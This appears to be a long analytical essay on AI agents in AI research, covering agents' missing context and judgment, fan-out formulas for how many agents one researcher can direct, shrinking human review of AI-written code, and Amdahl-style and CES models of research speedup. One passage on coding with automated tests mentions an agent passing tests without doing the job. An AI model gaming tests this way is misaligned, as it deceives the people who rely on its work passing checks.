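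Finally, the tested models are no longer the newest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, so more reasoning seems to improve this kind of judgment at least somewhat, but the five failures persisted.

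### When one number measures success

Agents do much better at research when software can score the result. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent works on the training code of a small language model using a single graphics processor. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a short loop with a fixed objective, such as a lower training loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) or greater efficiency. The agent changes the code, trains the model, checks the score and tries another change. It can run overnight and needs almost no background on the project.

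The score replaces the judgment a researcher would otherwise need to decide whether a result is good. Because each trial is short, it also makes much of the project's history unnecessary. In the ablation example, knowing that a colleague's run collapsed in the second month could save a week of computing, but in a loop of short trials, an agent that doesn't know about an earlier failure can repeat it, see the bad score and move on, losing little time or compute. Autoresearch doesn't show whether agents mainly lack context or judgment, because its design reduces the need for both.

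Other results with clear measures point the same way. Kirgis and colleagues list a Prime Intellect project in which agents searched for ways to train a small model faster and beat the human baseline. At Anthropic, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than people had in a limited comparison. Both results come from the developers' own reports.

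People still supply knowledge in such projects, but they do it at the start, by choosing the measure and writing the code that the agent begins from. Karpathy had to decide that gains on a very small model were worth having, although some may not carry over to a large one. A badly chosen measure will lead the agent to improve the wrong thing all night.

Someone also has to check whether an improvement is due to chance. Suppose an agent tries a hundred changes that have no real effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the hundred will look about half a point better than the starting code. Repeating every winning run from several new starting points would catch most of these false improvements, and an agent can follow that rule without understanding the project. Choosing the measure is much harder to reduce to a rule.

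How much this matters depends on how much AI research can be scored. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid gains where success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems cheaper and faster, but doubt these gains will lead to explosive progress. The paper concedes that nobody on the team knows how much work at the leading companies is open-ended. If most of it can be scored, agents' poor judgment may matter less than the two rejections suggest.

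The AI referees might make it possible to score open-ended work. If they can tell good research from bad, developers could train models on their verdicts, and the models might acquire some of the judgment that the agents lacked. But the referees reviewed only weak papers from the agents. Testing whether they can tell good papers from bad would require giving them a mix of accepted and rejected papers, none of which were in their training data.

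### What OpenAI's researchers say about ideas and judgment

OpenAI's staff work on their own projects, with newer models than those in the shadow evaluations. In the company's interviews, pre-training staff, who had credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, described working out some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with Codex. According to Infobae, one of them credited Codex with key insights during that work.

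Codex's contributions came up in conversation, where a researcher keeps supplying context, such as what the team has tried and why it suspects the learning rate. If a model produces better ideas in that setting than it does alone, missing context may be part of what holds it back. But the researcher also chooses which of the model's suggestions to take up. A conversation that yields one useful suggestion and nine useless ones can look like a successful collaboration, while an agent working alone might spend a week on one of the useless ones.

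iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* that staff still think they have better judgment than the agents in picking promising directions and assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some told the company that agents lack "research taste", and TechRadar also lists planning experiments as a weak point.

Three of these complaints match the shadow evaluations, where the agents chose poor data, wrote unclear papers and gave up on good directions too early. The agreement carries some weight because one set of observations comes from inside a company and the other from outside researchers, using different models. The complaint about code is more ambiguous, because good code in a shared project follows conventions that the team may never have written down. An agent's code can look poor simply because the agent doesn't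 know them.

These are opinions, and agents' judgment will be difficult to measure from everyday use, because a company can't measure how often agents choose the right project if nobody asks them to choose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning remained rare among the tasks that staff gave to agents between January and August. Researchers may keep planning for themselves because agents do it badly, or because they enjoy it and feel responsible for it.

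One result from the November report weighs a little against the idea that AI agents mainly lack context. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The engineer would learn the project over the following weeks, while the newest model would keep starting from nothing. The researchers may have been thinking mostly of speed, and the choice pairs the engineer with an old model. But they evidently don't value an assistant's growing knowledge of the project above everything else.

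One pre-training researcher claims to be better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but has no confidence that this will remain true for long. This is one person's guess, but it comes from the team whose account of where ideas originate changed between two models released less than three months apart. If the change reflects better models, judgment can improve without any lasting memory of the project. It might also reflect researchers learning to have more productive conversations with Codex.

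### An experiment that would separate the causes

The test suggested earlier, which gives some agents a full brief and others a bare request, would help considerably in separating the two explanations. A company could run it on real jobs from projects already under way, assigning each job to a condition at random. A third condition would give the agent the bare request and the project's full records, including old runs, code history, messages and meeting notes. Other staff would grade the results without knowing which condition each job was in.

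Testing agents with only the full records could be misleading. The records might run to many millions of tokens, and picking out the relevant message takes judgment, so an agent could fail even though the fact was there. The short brief removes that difficulty. If success rose from 35% to 80% with the brief but stayed near 35% with the records, the problem would be missing context, and agents would be bad at finding it in the records. If success stayed near 35% in all three conditions, better notes wouldn't help. The records would also have to stop at the date of each request, so that the agent couldn't look up what the team did next.

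The company would also need to test people. An agent given a brief might still fail half the time because the jobs are hard, in which case a skilled person would often fail too. Giving the same briefs to engineers who are new to the project would show how much of the remaining gap is specific to agents.

Detecting a rise from 35% to 50% with the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect) takes about 170 jobs per condition. That is too many for a shadow evaluation, in which experts spend days on each review. It is a modest number for a company whose researchers often run four or more agents at once, although writing the briefs and grading the results would take considerable staff time.

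None of the published 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here has run this test, but several come near it. METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers suggested that project knowledge helps people a great deal. OpenAI's engineers saw a similar benefit with agents after writing down their method for investigating slowdowns. They had no comparison group, so their experience shows only that missing context can be the main obstacle in recurring work with a clear measure.

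RExBench, a benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, could provide part of the missing comparison. Agents must implement 12 extensions of published AI research and are given the hypothesis and instructions for each. Running the same extensions without the hypothesis would show how much worse agents perform when they have to decide for themselves what to test.

Kirgis and colleagues cite the most direct evidence for missing judgment, an experiment by Ben Ou and Greg Burnham at Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game repeatedly and could write down what they had learned, but they were playing no better after 30 attempts. However, the models wrote the notes themselves, so the notes may have been useless. If the models still didn't improve with notes from an experienced player, missing context would be a much less likely explanation.

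## How many agents one researcher can direct

The researcher has to spend time supplying whatever facts or judgment an agent lacks. If each ablation takes an hour of the researcher's time, one researcher can direct at most eight in an eight-hour day, however many agents are available. Robotics researchers encountered the same limit more than twenty years ago, when they asked how many robots one person could control.

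### A formula from robotics

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without human attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring performance back up. For an AI agent, interaction time covers all the person's work on a job, from choosing it to merging the result.

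Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes of a researcher's time per job and works alone for 50. It takes up 10 minutes of every 60, or a sixth of the researcher's attention, so the researcher can keep six such agents busy. That number is the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The fan-out here is 50/10 + 1 = 6. The researcher starts the first agent, moves on to the second, and finishes with the sixth just as the first agent completes its work. The ablation needs an hour of human time, so it would reach the same fan-out only if the agent could work alone for five hours.

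In practice, fan-out, the number of robots one operator can direct, has ranged from less than one, for robots that need two or three operators each, to between 12 and 16. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) stressed in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the interface matters as well as the robot's autonomy. An operator who can see at a glance what one robot needs has more time for the others.

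### What the formula assumes

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on drone operators, treats the formula as an upper bound for identical, independent vehicles. Agents on a research project are often neither identical nor independent. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may need the other's results before it can start. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eleven split up their code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

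The formula also requires the person to know when neglect time has run out. An operator can see on a screen that a drone has drifted off course, but an agent that picked the wrong baseline in its first minute looks fine for the next 50 minutes, even though its true neglect time was about a minute. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore used a different quantity, activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A robot may be able to work for an hour even if no sensible operator would leave it alone that long.

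The example also assumes that the researcher does nothing except direct agents. Someone who spends half the day on reading, meetings and thinking can direct three agents instead of six.

Finally, the original formula has no place for the time agents spend waiting. Missy Cummings, who studied drone operators at MIT, and her colleagues later added it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

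If each agent waits 10 minutes on average before the researcher gets to it, fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3.5.

Some waiting is unavoidable because agents don't finish at evenly spaced times. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the wait, treating 50 and 10 minutes as averages and letting the actual times vary randomly (in an exponential distribution). With four agents, a researcher completes about 3.6 jobs an hour, and each agent waits about 6 minutes per job. With six agents, the researcher completes 4.8 jobs an hour and the wait is 14 minutes. With ten, it is 5.9 jobs and 42 minutes. The maximum is six jobs an hour, so going from six to ten agents adds roughly one job an hour and triples the wait.

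Waiting matters less for software agents than for aircraft, since an agent can safely sit idle until its question is answered. Waiting still matters when the agent is holding expensive computers, or when it asks its question just after the researcher has gone home.

Robotics researchers haven't settled on a formula. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new model and reports that it is more accurate than the common ones, which rely on neglect time. The simple neglect-time formula is still useful for seeing which quantities matter, but it shouldn't be used to predict how many agents a particular researcher can direct.

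### Longer jobs and longer reviews

Agents' time horizons have grown quickly, but that doesn't necessarily mean researchers will be able to run more and more of them. The table shows a few cases. In the last column, a job twice as long counts double, and the first row is set at 1.

| Case | Agent works alone (minutes) | Human time per job (minutes) | Fan-out | Jobs in 8 hours | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
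| Starting point | 50 | 10 | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| Researcher needs 5 minutes to recall each project | 50 | 15 | 4.3 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Jobs twice as long | 100 | 10 | 11 | 48 | 2 |
| Jobs twice as long, and human time doubles too | 100 | 20 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| Same jobs, agents twice as fast | 25 | 10 | 3.5 | 48 | 1 |

The comparison between rows holds even though nobody would handle 48 jobs a day. In the third row, the agents take on bigger jobs that take the researcher no longer to brief and review, and the work done doubles. In the fourth, the bigger jobs take twice as long to brief and review, so the longer horizon doesn't increase the work done. Longer horizons therefore help only if human time per job grows more slowly than job size.

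The last row shows why fan-out is a poor measure of success. Faster agents finish sooner, so the researcher can keep fewer of them busy, and fan-out is higher with slower agents even though the amount of work is the same. A better measure is how much usable work the researcher gets per minute of attention.

Human time plausibly grows more slowly than the size of the job, at least up to a point. In the invented split of the hour spent on the ablation, choosing the job, writing the brief and merging took 30 minutes, and a job twice the size might not need more time for those steps. If only steering and checking double, the researcher spends an hour and a half on twice the work.

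But longer jobs also fail more often. OpenAI's October success rates for unaided agents were 46% for three-hour jobs and 35% for six-hour jobs. At those rates, if a six-hour job takes one and a half times as much human time as a three-hour job, the researcher gets almost the same amount of successful work per hour of attention from either. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the researcher gains little from handing over longer jobs until agents become more reliable at them.

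Checking agents' work is the part of human time most likely to grow. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads roughly 5. A researcher reading everything couldn't keep up with even one agent while it was writing. Directing several agents therefore depends on leaving most of their output unread and knowing which parts to look at.

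### The cost of switching

The five minutes of recall in the table are the time a researcher needs to switch between projects. When they turn from the ablation to an agent that is cleaning a dataset, they have to remember what that agent was doing and what worried them about it the day before.

Danjou runs between five and twenty agents across his company's departments. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, he draws on two lines of research to explain why this is tiring. Sophie Leroy, who studies organisations, coined the term "attention residue" for the part of a person's attention that stays on the task they have just left. In her experiments, people did worse on a second task when they had to leave the first one unfinished. Gloria Mark observed office workers and found that they took more than twenty minutes to return fully to a task after an interruption.

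The 20 minutes measure how long an interrupted task waited. Only part of that time was lost, because Mark's office workers typically worked on two other tasks before returning to the first. Adding all 20 minutes to the 10 minutes of interaction in the example would cut fan-out to 2.7, which overstates the loss. The interruptions she studied also came mostly from outside, whereas a researcher can often choose when to look at an agent.

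Leroy's result probably carries over better in one respect, because a researcher who turns away from a running agent always leaves a task unfinished, and six agents mean six unfinished tasks. But her participants switched between unrelated tasks. If four of a researcher's six agents are running variations on the same ablation, they all draw on the same project context, and switching between them should be much easier than switching between four projects. Her participants also had no assistant to summarize where each task stood for them.

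Reports from developers who direct agents are less controlled, but their situation is closer to the researcher's. One developer in the *ParallelPilot* interviews, who runs five or six agents at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another returned to a session and could not remember what they had asked the agent to do. Of the 16 developers in the project's later experiment, 14 said switching between sessions was mentally taxing and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions. These studies did not measure the minutes lost per switch, so the five minutes in the table are still an assumption.

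Danjou can manage about half a dozen agents on a good day and says that fifteen leave him "underwater by noon". Letting several agents finish and reviewing their work in one pass helps him more than any tool he has installed. When he needs to think hard, he runs only one agent. He is one chief executive, and much of his agents' work is marketing and sales, but the split he describes should apply to research too. An agent watching a training run needs a minute of attention every few hours, while one helping to work out why the extra term improves the model needs an answer every few minutes, and a researcher can't hold six such conversations at once.

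### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI has published the most detailed numbers on how many agents researchers run. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* that the October figure was 5.7 per researcher per day. At peak times, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents, and over a tenth of all researchers ran at least sixteen.

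The 5.7 measures something different from the fan-out of 6 in the worked example, though the numbers happen to be close. The 5.7 comes to about 46 agent-hours a day. Nearly six agents would be running at any moment if those hours all fell within the researcher's working day, but fewer than two if they were spread evenly over day and night.

Both sets of figures also include subagents, which an agent launches to handle parts of a job. A researcher who is talking to three agents, each with four subagents, counts as running fifteen. The fan-out in the robotics sense is three, because the researcher briefs three agents and checks three results. The tenth of staff who run sixteen or more agents may therefore be talking to only a few of them. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the agents its staff launched directly.

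Running time is also a poor measure of what the agents achieved. An afternoon of agent work adds the same amount to the total whether the job succeeds or fails. An agent that watches a training run for twelve hours overnight adds one and a half agent-workdays, although no person would have sat there for twelve hours. Monitoring was among the kinds of work that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August, so the effect on the total could be large.

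Each agent also tends to add less when many work on the same problem. Naam argues from existing experiments in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help solve problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

Counting an agent-workday as a human workday can also understate the work done, because agents finish some tasks several times faster than a person would. A sound conversion requires knowing what the agents delivered.

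In a passage about agent use, Free Press Journal reports that output for OpenAI's typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August. Code shipped per active contributor rose only several-fold compared with levels before 2025. The starting points differ, but the gap is wide enough to show that agent use and useful output don't rise at the same rate. OpenAI says some of its measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that the computing power available for experiments has also grown significantly since 2025.

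Researchers differ widely in how much they use agents. OpenAI reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Fortune (2026), covering the company's September figures, described a few users as comfortable with many agents and most as using them sparingly and hesitantly. The heaviest users may be better at directing agents, or they may have work that splits up easily, such as testing hundreds of settings against one score. Their high usage could also come from a few agents with very large numbers of subagents.

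Olsen and Wood's equation suggests a more informative measure. In robotics, experimenters can find fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. A company with OpenAI's records could plot accepted results per researcher against the number of agents each researcher launched directly, and look for where the curve flattens. The plot would still need careful interpretation, because researchers choose how many agents to run, and those whose jobs are easiest to hand over will choose more.

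### When review becomes the limit

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of how human checking changed as output rose at a mid-sized software company outside AI research. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it goes in. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and by the end of the study it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

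The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of that rise came from AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the gain.

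The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share a person approved without comment stayed near half. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment, a rough measure of careful reviewing, rose about 1.7 times, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

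The fan-out formula counts only the time of the person directing the agents, not the time colleagues spend on review. Suppose each of the 48 jobs in the worked example also needs a 10-minute review from a colleague. One researcher with six agents would then use up a colleague's entire day. If everyone on the team worked this way, each person would split the day between directing their own agents and reviewing other people's jobs, and would complete half as many of their own.

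The company dealt with this by skipping much of the human review, and it is not clear that this did harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old reviews may have been a formality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss incidents, defects that nobody has found yet, and code that becomes harder to maintain. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests that month.

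Research code would probably be harder for an AI reviewer to check, because the reviewer may have no more information than the agent about which baseline the team trusts.

Data from open repositories suggests that AI developers are heading the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The study also identifies "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests received a formal review from another person, down from about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. Even the earlier rate was lower than one might expect. For AI-assisted pull requests in general, the typical gap in review rate was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared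 once the study gave each contributor equal weight. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a small number of very productive people.

Popular public repositories show a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had written for such repositories and found that 61% had no recorded review, though they caution that maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace. People wrote only 28% of the recorded review comments, and agents wrote the rest.

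### Tools for running more agents

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot after interviewing 14 developers, thinking that better software might help people keep track of their agents. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. One handed small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers mostly started a second agent to fill the time while the first one worked. They most needed to notice agents' errors and requests for clarification, but these were also what they most often missed, so an agent could stay stuck until someone happened to look.

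ParallelPilot adds three things to a developer's usual coding tools. A planning screen works out which tasks depend on each other or touch the same file and proposes which to run together. A logger saves what each agent did at three levels of detail, from raw records to short summaries. A dashboard shows the state of every agent, and a card blinks when an agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers tried ParallelPilot in a controlled comparison. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks on a demonstration app with the tool, and 20 minutes for six similar tasks on another app with an ordinary coding assistant. Long and colleagues varied the order and the pairing of tool and app. With ParallelPilot, participants completed 63% more tasks per minute, and 14 finished all six, compared with 8 without it. They ran an average of 3.25 agents at their peak with the tool and 2.31 without it. They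 said they would be comfortable supervising 4 agents in future with the tool and about 2.6 without it.

They also reported that keeping track took much less effort. Their agreement that they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale. In terms of the corrected formula, the tool seems to have cut waiting time and the time needed to recall each task.

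It helped them much less with controlling the work. Participants' ratings of how well their interventions redirected an agent, how much they felt in control and how much they trusted the output all rose slightly, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, though it did show large effects on tracking.

The tasks also left out most of what takes up a researcher's time. Participants didn't review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The tasks came with explicit requirements and acceptance criteria, and nobody needed months of project history to do them. Fifteen of the 16 participants rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so experts with their own routines might gain less. All 16 worked for the company whose researchers built the tool.

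An ordinary research job would therefore benefit less. In the worked example, halving the five minutes of recall would raise fan-out from 4.3 to 5. In the ablation, the researcher spent 10 minutes of their hour steering and 20 checking. A dashboard that flagged every question as soon as it arose would not shorten the checking.

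## How much speedup a human bottleneck allows in theory

The hours a researcher spends steering and checking agents limit how fast the whole job can be done, however many agents are running. Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic of such limits in 1967 for computers with many processors, where part of a program still has to run one step at a time.

### Amdahl's law for research

Suppose a piece of research used to take one unit of time. A person still has to do a fraction h of it, the human share, at human speed. Agents do the rest k times as fast. The work then takes h + (1 − h)/k, so

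speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If the human share of the work, h, is 0.2 and agents do the rest 10 times as fast as a person (k = 10), the new time is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original, a speedup of about 3.6. Doubling the agents' speed raises the speedup to 4.2, and agents 100 times as fast as a person raise it to 4.8. The speedup can't exceed 1/h, which is 5 here, because the human share would still take 0.2 of the original time even if the agents' work took no time. Halving h to 0.1 while keeping k at 10 gives a speedup of 5.3, more than infinitely fast agents could achieve with h at 0.2.

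The researcher who runs four ablations a week must do a much larger share of the work personally. With agents, they still have to work 20 of the original 40 hours, so the ceiling is 2. The uplift of 2 for that week equals the ceiling because it assumes that the researcher always has something else to do while an agent works. If they waited idly for agents six times as fast as a person, the uplift would be 1.7.

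If agents speed up only a small part of the work, the whole project gets only slightly faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a team that spends 20% of its time generating candidate designs. A generator 20 times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25.

In the formula, h is the person's share of the original working time, which is easy to confuse with their share of the new working time. In the example with a speedup of 3.6, the person's part takes 0.2 of the remaining 0.28 units, or 71% of the new working time. Someone who timed the researcher after the speedup and entered 0.71 as h would calculate a speedup of only about 1.35.

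### Where research differs from a computer program

The serial part of a program stays the same size when the computer gets more processors, but the human share of research can change. It can shrink, for example when agents learn to find the fair baseline without being told, and it can grow when they produce more output for people to review. So a calculation with a fixed h applies only to one kind of work at one time.

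Researchers can also change the mix of work they do. Someone unsure whether a half-point gain is real might once have spent an afternoon reasoning about it, because thirty repeat runs would have taken a week to set up. Now they can have agents do the thirty runs and skip most of the reasoning. John Gustafson made a similar point about computers in 1988, that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems in the same time. If a researcher spends 20% of the new week on work that only a person can do and 80% on work that now goes ten times as fast, the week contains as much work as 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 weeks did before. But this counts every extra run as worth as much as the runs the researcher would have chosen to do before agents.

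A researcher can also run several projects at once. The other processors sit idle while a program executes its serial part, but a researcher's agents can work on one project while the researcher thinks about another. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that the elapsed time of real work depends on when people are available and on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other. When projects overlap, the time agents take no longer limits the researcher's output, which in the example rises from 3.6 times the old level towards 5. It can't exceed 5 because each project still needs its fifth of human time. Switching between projects adds to that time, and if recalling where each project stood takes another 5% of the original time, the ceiling falls to 4.

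Some of the time in a research project is spent waiting for results, not on work by people or agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic improvement has made a model better. If a fifth of the original time went to waiting for training runs that can't be sped up, a project with h = 0.2 and k = 10 would speed up by a factor of only about 2.2. Researchers can work on other projects during some of that wait, but this won't make the first project finish sooner.

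### One coder and one assistant

Amdahl's formula takes k as given. For a single coder with one assistant, a slightly more detailed sum shows what k consists of and when delegation pays at all. It builds on the break-even sum for the ablation by counting the wait for the agent and by separating different ways of making sure that the code is sound. Suppose the person writes better code than the agent and therefore reads every line of the agent's work. Then

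speedup = W / (B + G + C + rW)

where W is the time to write the code by hand, B the time to brief the agent, G the time the agent takes to generate the code, C the time to check and touch it up, and r the share of attempts that the person rejects and rewrites from scratch.

Suppose a function takes 60 minutes to write by hand (W), while delegating it takes 5 minutes for the brief (B), 5 for generation (G) and 15 for checking (C). If the coder rejects one attempt in five and writes those functions by hand, the expected time is 37 minutes and the speedup is 1.6. Delegation saves time as long as the rejection rate r stays below 1 − (B + G + C)/W, which is 58% here. In unfamiliar code, where checking might take 45 minutes, delegation saves time only if the coder rejects less than 8% of attempts. An expert who could write the function in 25 minutes would save no time even if the agent never failed.

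Even if the agent generated code instantly, this coder's speedup would rise only from 1.6 to 1.9. The coder would spend most of the remaining time checking code and rewriting what was rejected.

The coder could save the 15 minutes of checking by not reading the code, but more bugs might get through. If skipping the check adds a 3% chance of a bug that takes ten hours to fix, the expected time lost is 18 minutes, slightly more than the check takes. If the added chance is 1%, the expected loss is 6 minutes, and the speedup rises to 2.1.

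The best case for the coder is a task with good automated tests, because the agent can retry until the tests pass and the coder rejects fewer attempts. The main danger is then that the agent passes the tests without doing the job. With 2% of attempts rejected and a 0.5% chance of losing ten hours to such a cheat, the function takes about 14 minutes and the speedup is 4.2. Briefing and generation still take 10 minutes, so better testing alone can't raise this coder's speedup above 6. Larger gains also require shorter briefs and faster agents, or several jobs running in parallel.

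### How well cheap work can stand in for scarce work

In Amdahl's formula, every piece of research needs its human part and its delegated part in fixed proportions. The researcher who ordered thirty runs to avoid an afternoon's thinking broke that rule by using more of what had become cheap and less of what had stayed expensive. Economists describe such trades with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different inputs into an amount of output. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Applied to a researcher's week, it is

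output = (h·x^ρ + (1 − h)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x is the amount of work that only a person can do and y the amount of work that agents can help with, each as a multiple of its level before agents. The elasticity σ measures how readily people substitute one for the other. If the time needed per unit of y falls by 1% relative to x, a researcher who divides their time optimally raises the ratio of y to x by σ%. If agents cut that relative time to a tenth, the ratio rises by a factor of 10^σ.

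With the best split of time, the speedup works out at

speedup = (h + (1 − h)·k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0, the two kinds of work are always used in the same ratio, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ is very large, agents' work can replace human work completely, so the researcher gives up the slow kind of work and the speedup is k.

An intermediate case is σ = 0.5, again with h = 0.2 and k = 10. Before agents, the researcher spent 8 hours of a 40-hour week on work that only they could do and 32 hours on the rest. With agents, the best split is about 17.7 hours and 22.3 hours. The human-only work rises to 2.2 times its old level and the other work to 7 times, a ratio of about 3.2, or the square root of ten, as σ requires. Output is 1/(0.2/2.2 + 0.8/7), or about 4.9 times the old level. If the researcher had kept the old split instead of moving about ten hours a week to human-only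 work, output would have been only 3.6 times the old level.

The choice of σ matters much more when agents are very fast.

| σ | Speedup at k = 10 | Speedup at k = 100 | Ceiling as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 62 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 39.8 | None |
| 2 | 8.2 | 80.2 | None |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10 | 100 | None |

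When σ is below 1, the speedup always has a ceiling of h^(−1/(1 − σ)). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches the same expression from a model of a whole company in which AI systems can do some research tasks and only people can do the others. It uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. Unlike the table, it also accounts for the computers that automated work needs to run on. With a fixed stock of computers, a company approaches the ceiling only as its AI systems get more done per unit of computing.

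Growth economists call the human part in such models a weak link. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, summarises a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate research but growth speeds up less than one might expect, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one and the work left to people improves slowly. The same function can also describe substitution between researchers and computers, as in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu. In that case, a σ below 1 means that a shortage of computers for experiments limits progress however much labour a company has.

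A single σ for all of research is probably too simple. Thirty repeat runs can replace some of the thinking about whether a half-point gain is real, but extra runs won't reveal that the team stopped trusting the old data mix. A company may get past a bottleneck easily at first and then find that the remaining human work is hard to replace, which would make σ fall as the agents improve.

### What eight times as much code implies

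The production function links the amount of code researchers produce to their overall output, so it is useful for more than hypothetical weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, lead author of the paper that introduced time horizons, used that one number in a July 2026 note to estimate researcher uplift, and concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled it. He says the note gives his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

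Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before agents, which is roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable. He also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. He means "serial" uplift, so an uplift of two makes AI as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. That is worth more than having twice as many researchers.

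When σ = 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), researchers split their time as before and the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Kwa then works out what other values of σ imply.

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
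| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

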